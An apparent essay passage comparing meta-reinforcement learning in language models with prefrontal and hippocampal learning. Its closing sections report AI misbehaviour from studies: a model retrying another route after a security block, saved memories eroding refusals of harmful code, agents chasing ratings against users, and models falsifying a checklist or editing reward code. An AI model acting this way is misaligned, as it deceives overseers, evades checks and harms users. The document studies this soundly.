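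One test task was a dark room, a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent knows its own position and gets a reward only at the goal. Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories for each of their grid tasks, and the transformer learned to find new goals in context. On these tasks, it matched the final performance of a network trained by RL², the original reward-driven method. In a three-dimensional maze presented as images, the transformer came within 13% of RL²'s final performance.

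A control experiment showed that the training histories had to include the agents' improvement. A second transformer, trained the same way but only on data from agents that had already mastered their tasks, failed to explore or learn in context in most settings. When its context began with a mediocre agent's episodes in the dark room, it continued at roughly that level, whereas the first transformer improved until it was close to optimal. Near-optimal learning also required a context covering two to four episodes, because a shorter one contains too little of the improvement.

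The transformer can learn faster than the agents it imitates. Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of an agent's learning history, so the agent seemed to improve about ten times as fast, and the transformer learned to imitate this faster improvement.

### Predicting the best action

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, trained a transformer without learning histories. For each training task, they gave it a record of actions and rewards, which could come from random behavior, and a situation from the same task. They trained it to predict the best action in that situation. In a new task, the resulting model, which they call a decision-pretrained transformer, starts with an empty record, samples actions from its predicted probabilities, and adds the results to the record.

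This training doesn't reward exploration, but the transformer still explores when the best action is uncertain. In the earlier two-armed bandit with independent arms, each arm starts with a 1/2 chance of being the better one, so the transformer should choose each half the time. If the left arm gives a reward on its first pull, its chance of being better rises to 2/3. After three rewards in three pulls, the chance is 4/5, and the transformer should still choose the right arm with probability 1/5. Thompson sampling explores in the same way. Lee and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the transformer fits its training data perfectly and whoever chose the recorded actions had no inside knowledge of the task.

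The transformer matched Thompson sampling and UCB on bandits with five arms. In a dark room task with goals that were not in its training data, it earned an average reward of 61.5 when given records of random behavior that had earned only 1.1. It also discovered structure that the recorded behavior did not use. When the rewards of different arms followed a common linear formula, it did nearly as well as LinUCB, which was given the formula's features.

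This method is hard to apply because someone has to know the best action in every training task. Lee and colleagues showed that the actions of agents already trained on those tasks work almost as well, but this still requires solving each task beforehand. An animal has no one to supply the best actions, so the method is closer to Hochreiter's training with correct answers than to training by dopamine.

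### Learning values from recorded experience

Both methods learn by imitation, so they can't easily do better than the best behavior available to imitate. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) brought reward back into the outer loop. Its transformer outputs a policy, a value V for each state and a value Q for each action, and is trained only on recorded experience, which can be mediocre.

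The training moves Q(s, a) toward r + γV(s′), much as in the Q-learning described earlier, and moves V toward the higher Q values among the recorded actions. The policy then imitates each recorded action with a weight of exp((Q − V)/λ). If λ is 1, an action has a weight of about 2.7 when its Q is one point above V, and 0.37 when its Q is one point below.

This lets a policy combine parts of different records. For example, one route through a maze may start well and then go off course, while another starts badly but passes through the same junction and reaches the goal. The second route gives the junction a high value, which raises the value of the first route's opening moves. A policy can then follow the first route to the junction and the second route from there to the goal.

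Liu and colleagues found evidence of this. Trained only on mediocre records, their transformer earned more reward than the best recorded episode, whereas versions without Q-learning never did. In their main tests, it had the highest average on all six sets of tasks. In the dark room it earned 66, compared with 43 for algorithm distillation and 22 for a decision-pretrained transformer. Part of the advantage came from a separate network that condensed recent experience into a short summary. On a task where a simulated robot must discover which way to run, removing this network reduced the reward more than removing Q-learning did.

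The name "in-context Q-learning" is a little misleading, because the updates to Q and V change the transformer's weights during training. On a new task, only its context changes. The results don't show whether its activations then carry out similar updates, as they do in the transformer Jiuqi Wang and colleagues studied.

### Reward summed over several attempts

Reinforcement fine-tuning usually treats each attempt at a task separately, which discourages a model from using one attempt to prepare for the next. Suppose an agent has three attempts at a lock. On each attempt, a quick guess earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. The agent can instead spend the first attempt examining the lock, which earns nothing but reveals how to open it.

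| First attempt | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Examine the lock | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the outer loop credits the first attempt only with its own reward, guessing earns 0.3 and examining earns 0, so training makes examining less likely. If it credits the first attempt with the sum of the rewards from all attempts, guessing earns 0.9 and examining earns 2, so training makes examining more likely. The two-visit mazes that Duan and colleagues used gave recurrent networks the same kind of incentive.

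Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, applied the idea to Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in a method called LaMer. The model gets up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the attempt and the reflection go into the context for the next attempt. The credit for attempt n is

G(n) = g(n) + γg(n+1) + γ²g(n+2) + …,

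where g(n) is the reward from attempt n and γ, usually 0.6, sets how much later attempts count. The reward on the next attempt also trains the model to write useful reflections.

LaMer stops at the first success, which makes exploration less valuable than in the table. With γ = 0.6, guessing at the lock would be worth 0.48 and examining it 0.6, but with γ = 0.3, guessing would be worth more (0.38 compared with 0.3). In the experiments, a γ of 0.6 worked best for two of the three main tasks, and 0.9 worked best for MineSweeper, where the player has to deduce the positions of hidden mines.

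The other two tasks were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop, a simulated online store. The strongest baseline, GiGPO, trained the same model on the same number of attempts but treated them as independent. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Sokoban, 1 attempt | Sokoban, up to 3 | MineSweeper, 1 attempt | MineSweeper, up to 3 | Webshop, 1 attempt | Webshop, up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
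| GiGPO | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

LaMer's first attempts were worse than the baseline's on MineSweeper and Webshop, as expected of a model that gives up some immediate reward for information. Its first attempts were no worse on Sokoban, where the whole board is visible, so there is less to discover.

Some of the gain could come from variety, because LaMer's attempts varied more than the baseline's, which makes a success among them more likely. But the content kept in context also mattered. In Sokoban, the model solved 56.4% of the puzzles when its context kept only the reflections and 34.8% when it kept only the earlier attempts. The feedback is simpler than the scores in GPT-4.1's number puzzles. Every retry follows a failure and restarts the same puzzle, so a model that has hit a mine may only need to remember where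 the mine was.

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, used a similar objective to train a model to answer questions with a search engine. In their method, MR-Search, the model searches Wikipedia, gives an answer, reflects and tries again, usually for three attempts. During training, a program compares every answer with the correct one, and each attempt receives credit for its own reward and the rewards of later attempts.

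MR-Search was more accurate than Search-R1, which rewards a single final answer. Across seven sets of questions, average accuracy rose from 42.1% with Search-R1 to 46.0% with MR-Search for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 34.7% to 41.4% for one with 3 billion. These are relative gains of 9.2% and 19.3%. On an eighth set, which needs longer searches, the larger model gained 10.2%. MR-Search's advantage over the best competing method, StepResearch, was smaller, at about 6% and 9% on the first seven sets.

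MR-Search also tested the summed reward directly by crediting each attempt only with its own result. This lowered the larger model's average from 46.0% to 43.8%, removing more than half of its gain over Search-R1. Giving no reward for the first two of four attempts helped on the eighth set but hurt on the other seven, so extra exploration seems worthwhile mainly when questions are hard.

Training can also reward exploration directly. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) adds a bonus for responses that differ from the model's other responses to the same problem. This produces more variety, but it doesn't train the model to use what it learned from one attempt in the next.

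### The closest match to the prefrontal account

| Training | What changes the weights | Whose experience | Reward available in a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal simulations | Reward | The network's own | Yes |
| Next-token prediction | The next token | Text by other people | If the prompt includes it |
| Algorithm distillation | A learning agent's next action | Other agents' | Yes |
| Decision-pretrained transformer | The best action | Any record | Yes |
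| In-context Q-learning | Recorded rewards | Other agents' | Yes |
| LaMer | Reward over several attempts | The model's own | Feedback after each failure |
| MR-Search | Reward over several attempts | The model's own | No |

Among the methods for language models, LaMer is the closest to prefrontal meta-reinforcement learning. It uses reward to update the model's weights, trains on experience produced by the model's own choices, and gives early attempts credit for later success. MR-Search has nearly the same outer loop, but on a new question the model receives only its own reflections and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Its inner loop is therefore not in-context reinforcement learning in the sense used here.

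LaMer still differs from the theory in its starting point. The simulated prefrontal network began with random weights, so its fast learning had to come from training on reward. Qwen3-4B had already learned from text how to use its context, so training on reward probably improved an existing ability. This sequence is more like the model that Blanco-Pozo and colleagues proposed for mice, in which prediction trains the cortex and reward trains only the choice of actions.

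Algorithm distillation and decision pretraining train networks by imitation, without rewarding them, but the resulting networks still learn from reward in their context. A language model that learns from scores in its context may therefore have acquired the ability without being rewarded during training.

### Transfer to unfamiliar tasks

All these methods transfer to new examples of a familiar kind of task. In one of Laskin's grids, an agent had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, whose positions could be combined in 6,561 ways. After training on fewer than 2,000 of these combinations, the transformer performed almost optimally on mostly new ones.

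Transfer is harder when the new tasks follow different statistics. Laskin and colleagues trained networks on bandits in which the odd-numbered arms were usually better, then tested them on bandits in which the even-numbered arms usually were. The transformer that had imitated UCB did nearly as well as UCB itself, while the reward-trained RL² network failed, probably because UCB treats all arms alike, whereas reward training favors a network that checks the odd arms first. Training on linked arms similarly hurt transfer in the prefrontal simulations.

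In-context Q-learning transferred only partly to tasks outside its training range. Its average return was 813 when Liu and colleagues tested it on running directions from the same range as the training directions, and 665 when the test directions were outside that range. The decision-pretrained transformer's average return dropped from 591 to 205.

Jiang and colleagues used LaMer to train a model on four types of household chore in a text simulation, then tested it on two others. It succeeded at 81.0% of chores that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with 36.0%. LaMer also outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on Sokoban puzzles with more boxes and MineSweeper boards with more mines, although both methods did worse as the difficulty increased.

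MR-Search was trained on two of its seven main question sets but also improved on the other five, and it continued to benefit when given more attempts than it had in training. But all of these questions involved searching Wikipedia, and LaMer's harder tests used the same games and simulated household as its training. It remains open whether practice at exploring a MineSweeper board would help a model explore an online store.

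## Reasoning models and the learning of search and self-correction

LaMer trains a model over several separate attempts at a task, whereas a reasoning model can make all its attempts within a single response. Before it answers, it writes a chain of thought, which is long working where it can try an approach, check the result and switch to another. Companies train such models by reinforcement fine-tuning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

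Some researchers describe this training as meta-reinforcement learning, in which each problem is a task, the training is the outer loop, and the chain of thought is the inner loop. The reward doesn't specify how to search for an answer. But if the model is right more often when it checks its arithmetic, training will make checking more common, including on problems the model has never seen.

### Each problem as a task

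Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, set out a formal version of this idea. They start from a gap in the text that language models learn from. A textbook solution gives a series of steps, s₁ to sₙ, and an answer, a, but leaves out the dead ends. The full process is closer to

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a),

where q is the question and the z's are thoughts that never reach the page. One problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad has a solution of a few sentences, yet only a handful of more than 600 participants found it. The solution opens by drawing a line that splits a set of points roughly in half, and a reader can't see why until the end. A model that has to produce the solution directly must somehow arrive at that first line without the thoughts behind it. A chain of thought gives it room to write them out.

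With a new problem, the model doesn't know which answers will earn the reward, much as a bandit player doesn't know which arm is best. Suppose it gets K attempts, S₁ to S_K, and can read the earlier ones as it writes the next. Training can maximize either

E[r(S₁) + r(S₂) + … + r(S_K)] or E[r(S_K)],

where r is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. The first is the objective of RL², and the second counts only the last attempt. Take the earlier example of the lock, but with two attempts and a 0.6 chance that a quick guess works. Under the first objective, guessing twice earns 1.2 on average and examining the lock first earns 1, so training favors guessing. Under the second, guessing earns 0.6 and examining still earns 1.

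A chain of thought has no clear boundaries between attempts. The model can abandon an attempt halfway and go back to any earlier step, and only its final answer counts. Xiang and colleagues argue that the second objective still applies to this kind of search.

However, they doubted that reinforcement learning alone would produce such searches, and recommended first training models on written-out examples. Some models do not need the examples. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model, meaning one that has had only pretraining. Its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%. Its use of "Wait", which often introduces a second look at an earlier step, rose from 0.3 to 5.7 times per response.

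### Rewarding progress within a response

A reward for the final answer says nothing about which parts of a long chain of thought helped. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, address this by dividing the chain into stretches. After each stretch, a program cuts the reasoning off, tells the model that time is up and has it answer at once. Repeating this gives J(j), the chance of a correct answer after stretch j. The method then uses two quantities:

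progress bonus for stretch j = J(j) − J(j−1)

cumulative regret = Σ [J*(j) − J(j)],

where J*(j) is the best chance any version of the model could reach in j stretches. Nobody knows J*, so the example below assumes that it is always 1.

| Stretch | Chance of a correct answer | Progress bonus | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Depends on the chance before any reasoning | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
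| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The cumulative regret is 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.9. If the final answer is correct, ordinary training strengthens all four stretches equally, including the third, which made no progress. Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning adds the progress bonuses to the final reward, so the second and fourth stretches get more credit. The bonus has the same form as the temporal-difference error, with γ = 1 and no reward until the end.

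Qu and colleagues use progress as a stand-in for regret, but the two don't match exactly. If the chances had been 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, the last three bonuses would still have added up to 0.7, while the regret would have risen to 2.5. The bonuses show which stretches helped, but an improvement adds the same amount to their total whether it comes early or late.

The team first measured progress in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the responses of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They counted a new stretch of reasoning whenever the model wrote a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Accuracy rose with each stretch in responses that had 6 to 10 of them, but in responses with 41 to 45 it didn't rise consistently and sometimes fell. On these longer responses, the model did better if the team stopped it early, sampled several answers and took the most common one, which means much of the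 extra reasoning was not a useful search.

The new training raised accuracy slightly. Averaged over five mathematics tests, one model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from 54.5% to 55.9%, compared with 55.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Another improved from 44.9% to 47.1%, compared with 46.0%. The paper describes this as a two- to threefold relative gain because it compares the improvements (1.4 points against 0.5, for example) rather than the accuracies. The savings in tokens were larger. On AIME 2024, the trained model needed about a fifth as many tokens as the original to reach the same accuracy.

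### Learning to correct mistakes

Before reasoning models became common, language models were bad at correcting themselves. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash mathematics problems, told it after each answer that there might be an error, and asked it to try again. They did not tell the model whether its first answer was right. Its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second, because it changed 4.6% of the answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

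Training on examples of successful corrections hardly helped. The best version gained 1.8 points between attempts. One reason is that the examples contained an older model's mistakes, so during training the model got better at fixing those and worse at fixing its own. It also tended to take the safe option of giving the best first answer it could and leaving it almost unchanged, rather than correcting itself.

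Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model on its own attempts. They first rewarded good second attempts while keeping first attempts close to the original model's, so that there were still errors to correct. They then rewarded both attempts and gave a bonus for improving from one to the next. On the mathematics problems, second attempts had been 11.2 points worse than first ones before this training. Afterward they were about 4 points better, a gain of 15.6 points. The model had learned to use an earlier attempt without receiving a score for it, but the improvement between attempts was still modest.

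### The habits a base model needs

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior that the model already produces at least occasionally. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy et al., 2025) shows how much this matters in Countdown, a game like the number puzzle in the opening section. For example, a player might make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two base models of similar size started with similarly low accuracy, but after identical training, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

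Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Before any training on the game, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama. To test whether the habits caused the difference in performance, the team first trained Llama on a small set of worked examples of these habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama then did as well as Qwen.

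The examples worked equally well when all their solutions were wrong, as long as they showed the habits. Examples of meaningless placeholder text of the same length left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length alone wasn't enough. When the examples showed all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

This is good evidence that training selects among ways of searching, as the meta-learning account requires. As with LaMer, though, the model had already learned the components of the search from text or from examples written by another model, and reward determined how often the model used them.

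### When looking back at failures helps

Checking and backtracking aren't always worth the effort. *When Does In-Context Search Help* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) compares a model that reads its failed attempts with one that starts afresh each time. In the paper's theory, the most important factor is whether the model can find the first mistake in a failed attempt.

Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each with two options, of which only one is right. Choosing at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (1/2²⁰). If the model can find the first wrong step after each failure and avoid that option from then on, each failure settles one step, so it fails at most 20 times. If it can find mistakes only in the second half of a solution, it rules out one small branch at a time. Wolf and colleagues prove that, in this case, its chance of getting the first step right wouldn't improve during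 the first thousand or so attempts.

A model's criticism of its own work is often mistaken, so in the theory a rejection makes a step less likely rather than impossible. Each rejection multiplies the step's odds by e^−η, and the best η depends on how reliable the rejections are. If rejections are right three-quarters of the time, η = log(0.75/0.25) = log 3. A step with probability 1/2 then falls to 1/4 after one rejection and 1/10 after two. Wolf and colleagues also prove that this rule is the best way to add another attempt to a series, which may explain why training on correct answers would favor it. But the proof covers a simplified process, not the algorithms that companies use.

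Their experiments are small. When they planted an error in a chain of arithmetic, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could often identify the exact step, though it sometimes chose a later one. They also measured a small reasoning model's chance of solving AIME problems from successive points in its responses. In successful responses, this chance generally rose in several stages. Most self-corrections changed it very little, some lowered it, and a few raised it a lot. Many unsuccessful responses kept returning to steps that the model had already rejected, which the theory assumes won't happen.

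### New solutions or more frequent old ones

The gains from training might not reflect better search at all. The base model may already be able to produce the correct solutions, with training only making them more frequent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. An invented case with two problems shows how training can raise this share for one attempt and lower it for many:

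| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test with 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. When the team read the base model's working on the hardest problems it solved in one test, they found at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. Models trained on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, did learn to solve new problems.

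Part of the explanation lies in the training algorithm. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the usual method, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each problem and scores each one by

A = (r − average r)/(standard deviation of r).

If two solutions in a group of eight are correct, they score about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training favors the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training can also make the model lose solutions that the base model had. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces such losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training commits the model to one approach at the expense of others that sometimes worked.

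Cai and colleagues tried to overcome the first problem. They used 256 attempts to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that training can extend the limit of a model's ability, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning solved new problems without a teacher.

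Another answer comes from training over several attempts. Xiang and colleagues discuss experiments from 2024 in which Jonas Gehring and colleagues trained Llama models to write programs, giving them test results after each attempt. A model trained on single attempts did worse than its base model when both had many samples. Models trained on three or more attempts kept their advantage over the base model. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found may therefore result partly from rewarding single attempts.

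Zhang and colleagues located the effect of training more precisely. They let the base model write each response but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred next tokens differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens but recovered 90.5% of the gain in accuracy. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain by itself, so some of the gain comes from prompting a way of writing that the base model already had. The rest depended on later choices. Neither inserting "Wait" according to fixed rules nor using a sampling method that further favored the base model's most likely responses reproduced the benefit of those choices. Training seems to have taught the model which step to take at a few important points.

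The combined model also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. However, all these models are small or mid-sized, and training larger ones for much longer could have different effects.

Pass@k is not the decisive test for the comparison with the brain. Harlow's monkeys could have found the food by guessing, given enough tries. Practice made them faster, because they learned to choose correctly on the second trial. A reasoning model has improved in a similar way if it can solve in one response a problem that its base model needs a hundred responses to solve. To show that it has learned to search, though, researchers also need evidence that the later parts of its response make good use of the earlier parts. Kumar's results on second attempts provide some evidence of this, but Qu's analysis of long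 responses suggests that models soon lose this ability as a response gets longer.

### Search without a reward

During a chain of thought, the model receives no external reward. A monkey that lifts an object finds out whether there is food under it, but a model that writes "this gives 32" can check the result only against its own reasoning. The inner loop may therefore be search or inference rather than reinforcement learning.

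The simulated networks in the prefrontal theory also approximated Bayesian inference, so calling what a reasoning model does inference doesn't by itself set it apart from that theory. The difference is that a bandit player needs new evidence, because it can't work out an arm's payoff by thinking. In a mathematics problem, the question already determines the answer, and the model is uncertain only because it hasn't done enough computation.

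Qu and colleagues treat earlier reasoning as training data for an algorithm that runs in the context, with the model's own checks taking the place of rewards. Such checks can be useful, as when GPT-4.1 improved at number puzzles using scores it had given itself. Xu and colleagues also found activations that predict whether a solution will succeed. But a check can repeat the error in the working it is supposed to check, unlike an external reward such as food under an object.

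As with MR-Search, the outer loop learns from reward, but the inner loop is a learned search rather than in-context reinforcement learning. This distinction is less clear when the model can run a program and read the test results. In Gehring's experiments, reinforcement learning raised the share of programming problems that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved from 27.5% to 40.1%. When the team replaced the test results with results from unrelated problems, the model still improved from one try to the next, but by less, so it apparently used both the feedback and its own review of earlier tries.

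A similar control would help with chains of thought. An experimenter could change the outcome of one of the model's checks, for example from "too high" to "correct", without changing the calculation. If the checks work like rewards, the model should keep an approach it would otherwise have dropped.

### Imagined actions and hippocampal replay

The brain model closest to reasoning models also learns to think without a separate reward for thinking. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) extended the prefrontal theory by letting a recurrent network pause to imagine what it might do next.

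The network moves through a four-by-four maze with a hidden goal. Whenever it reaches the goal, it gets a reward and restarts from a random place. It has 20 seconds to collect as many rewards as possible. A move takes 0.4 seconds. Instead of moving, the network can spend 0.12 seconds on a rollout, an imagined path of up to eight moves. It chooses the moves with its own policy and predicts where each would lead. The imagined path, and whether it reached the goal, then become part of the network's next input.

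Jensen and colleagues trained five such networks on 8 million episodes and then froze their weights. The networks were not told when to use rollouts, but they used one on about 30% of steps, mostly early in a trial and far from the goal. When the experimenters forced more rollouts at the start of a trial, the networks needed fewer moves to reach the goal. The benefit was much smaller when the rollout's result was withheld from the network, so it came mainly from the information in the rollouts rather than the extra processing time.

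A rollout made its first move more likely if it reached the goal and less likely if it failed. Reward has the same effect on a policy in ordinary reinforcement learning, but here the outcome was imagined and only the network's activity changed. The lack of outside reward during thinking is therefore no reason to reject the comparison between reasoning models and the brain, but it does change which brain process is relevant.

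The team compared the networks with 94 people who played the same game. People also paused longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a trial. They paused longer where the networks were more likely to use a rollout, but the correlation was weak (0.19, or 0.07 after accounting for distance from the goal).

Jensen and colleagues suggest that rollouts correspond to replay in the brain. In replay, which sometimes occurs when a rat stands still, cells in the hippocampus fire in the order they would if the rat were running along a path. They reanalyzed recordings from rats that had to keep returning to a learned goal location in a maze. The replayed paths tended to avoid walls and pass through the goal. The rats' next move also matched the start of a replayed path more often if that path reached the goal. When a rat had several replays in a row, the later ones were more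 likely to reach the goal.

These findings fit the theory but don't show that replay changes what a rat does. The rat may already have intended to take a good path, and the replay may only have reflected that intention. Later replays might also look more successful because a rat that has just had a successful one is less likely to have another.

Reasoning models and Jensen's networks both learned from reward when to keep thinking and when to act. Jensen and colleagues built in the ability to imagine a path, called a rollout, whereas a language model also learns the form of its thinking, largely from text. A language model can also reread its thoughts because they stay in its context, while a rollout persists only through its effect on the network's activity.

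Thinking also took time in the maze, so every rollout left less time to collect rewards. By contrast, a reasoning model rewarded only for its final answer loses nothing by continuing until it reaches the length limit, which may be one reason long responses stop making progress. Simply penalizing length isn't a good solution, however. When Qu and colleagues tried it, average accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

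If the hippocampus supplies imagined paths to the prefrontal cortex, as the theory proposes, a replay that turns out better than expected should shift prefrontal activity toward the replayed moves, and one that turns out worse should shift it away from them. To test this prediction, experimenters would have to record both regions at once, just before the animal moves.

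## Where deployed models adapt

What a reasoning model works out in one response disappears with its context unless something saves it. Many agents built on language models save some of it in notes for later sessions or messages to other agents. Such an agent can behave differently a week later with the same weights. It would pass the frozen-weights test, but its learning would be in its notes as well as its activations.

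A deployed system can hold a change in four places:

1. the activations and key-value cache of a single context
2. text that the system writes and later rereads, such as memory files, summaries and messages between agents
3. weights that the developer updates between releases
4. weights that change while the system is in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives examples of the first three. It describes an internal model trained to work alone for long periods. When a security check blocked one of its actions, the model tried another way in the same run. On a different task, it posted a new method for training small language models publicly on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the post, but Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had already read it during a separate evaluation, and it used the method and credited the source. OpenAI later paused access to its model and trained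 it to keep following instructions on long runs.

Research systems provide a close example of the fourth. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested models that had updated their own weights. One of them, Absolute-Zero, writes coding tasks for itself and trains on its attempts to solve them. These models learned from their own tasks rather than from customers' requests.

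| Place | Example | How long the change lasts | Who can inspect or delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations and cache | OpenAI's model tries another way after a block | Until the context ends | Users can view the actions and end the session; reading activations requires access to the model |
| Text reread later | Opus 4.7 uses a method from another model's post | As long as a copy survives | Anyone could read the post; OpenAI closed it after others had used it |
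| Weights updated between releases | OpenAI trains its model to follow instructions on long runs | Until the next training or a return to an older version | The developer |
| Weights updated during use | Absolute-Zero trains on its own tasks | Until further training or a return to saved weights | Whoever runs the system |

Animals have nothing quite like the second place where deployed models adapt, their saved notes. A saved note outlasts its context, much as a synaptic change outlasts the task that caused it, but people and other models can read, copy or edit the note. Through the GitHub post, a discovery even passed between two companies' models without any training. That discovery was a belief about how to train a small model faster, so it doesn't show whether adaptation ever changes what a system works toward. To find that out, we need cases where a system's choices reveal its aims.

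### Saved memories

Some agents save the runs that earned good feedback and retrieve those most similar to a new task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) warns that an agent can then apply a strategy far outside the conditions where it worked.

Shao and colleagues tested how memory affects a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing ordinary software bugs and summarized the strategies that had helped. The team then asked it to write harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. Adding the strategies also raised the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining 25% of requests made with the strategies in context, it neither refused nor succeeded.

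The weights were the same in both conditions, so the saved text caused the change. But the agent didn't start looking for chances to do harm. It may have treated each request as one more programming job, or the extra text may have weakened the influence of its safety training. Comparing the saved strategies with unrelated text of the same length would help separate these explanations.

In a second experiment, the team wrote 40 histories of an agent's past actions and the feedback on them, in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each ending with a new request. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the action that had earned the best feedback in more than 60% of cases, even though it went against the interests of the user or the company. For example, a service agent whose refunds had earned good ratings might offer one to a customer who hadn't asked.

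The agent may be offering refunds because its aim has changed from serving the company to collecting good ratings. It could also have reasonably inferred that the company likes to give refunds, since nothing in the history suggests otherwise. An experimenter could test this by adding a clear rule against refunds and leaving the ratings unchanged. If the agent still offered refunds, it would be much harder to explain them by a mistaken belief about what the company wants.

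Self-training, which changes a model's weights, also made models less safe. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested did worse on safety tests after training on data it had generated. They measured safety every 10 steps during 200 steps of Absolute-Zero's training and found a gradual decline. A computer-use agent trained on its own past failures began to carry out harmful instructions that it used to refuse. Memory files and weight updates can therefore cause similar changes in behavior, but deleting a memory file reverses only the changes it caused.

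### Feedback that favors the wrong objective

In-context reward hacking occurs when feedback in the context leads a model to raise a score in a way nobody intended. Pan and colleagues described the problem in 2024. As *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) summarizes their work, a model that keeps revising its output to improve one measure, such as engagement, often worsens another, such as toxicity.

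*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter et al., 2024) showed that feedback can lead a model to strategies it would almost never try otherwise. In one task, the model had a checklist of research jobs, some unfinished. It got a high reward only if it edited the checklist to make the jobs look finished. After each low score, a program showed the model its reward and prompted it to reflect on how to do better.

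GPT-4o-mini falsified the checklist in 2% of these series of attempts, but never in 10,000 single attempts without feedback. Luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The single-attempt result suggests a true rate that is probably below 3 in 10,000, and at that rate ten independent attempts would produce a falsified checklist less than 0.3% of the time. More capable models falsified the checklist more often, in up to 97% of series.

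Much of this was a change in beliefs about how to get the reward. The prompt had asked the model to do better, and only falsifying the checklist earned a high reward. Sometimes the model tried to finish the remaining jobs, although the prompt said it was too late. But in other cases, it first reported honestly that the jobs were unfinished, then planned and carried out a deception of the user. In those cases the model already knew the jobs were unfinished, so the change was in its willingness to give up honesty for reward. That is closer to motivation-relevant adaptation, although the model may have put reward first all along and not seen how to get it.

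None of the models tampered with the code that calculated the reward when they learned from feedback in their context alone. The team then trained GPT-4o-mini on its successful attempts from several such tasks. In two of three repetitions, the trained model edited its reward code in very rare cases, even with no earlier feedback in its context. Training on successes from single attempts never led to this. The experiment was small, but it shows how behavior discovered in context can pass into the weights.

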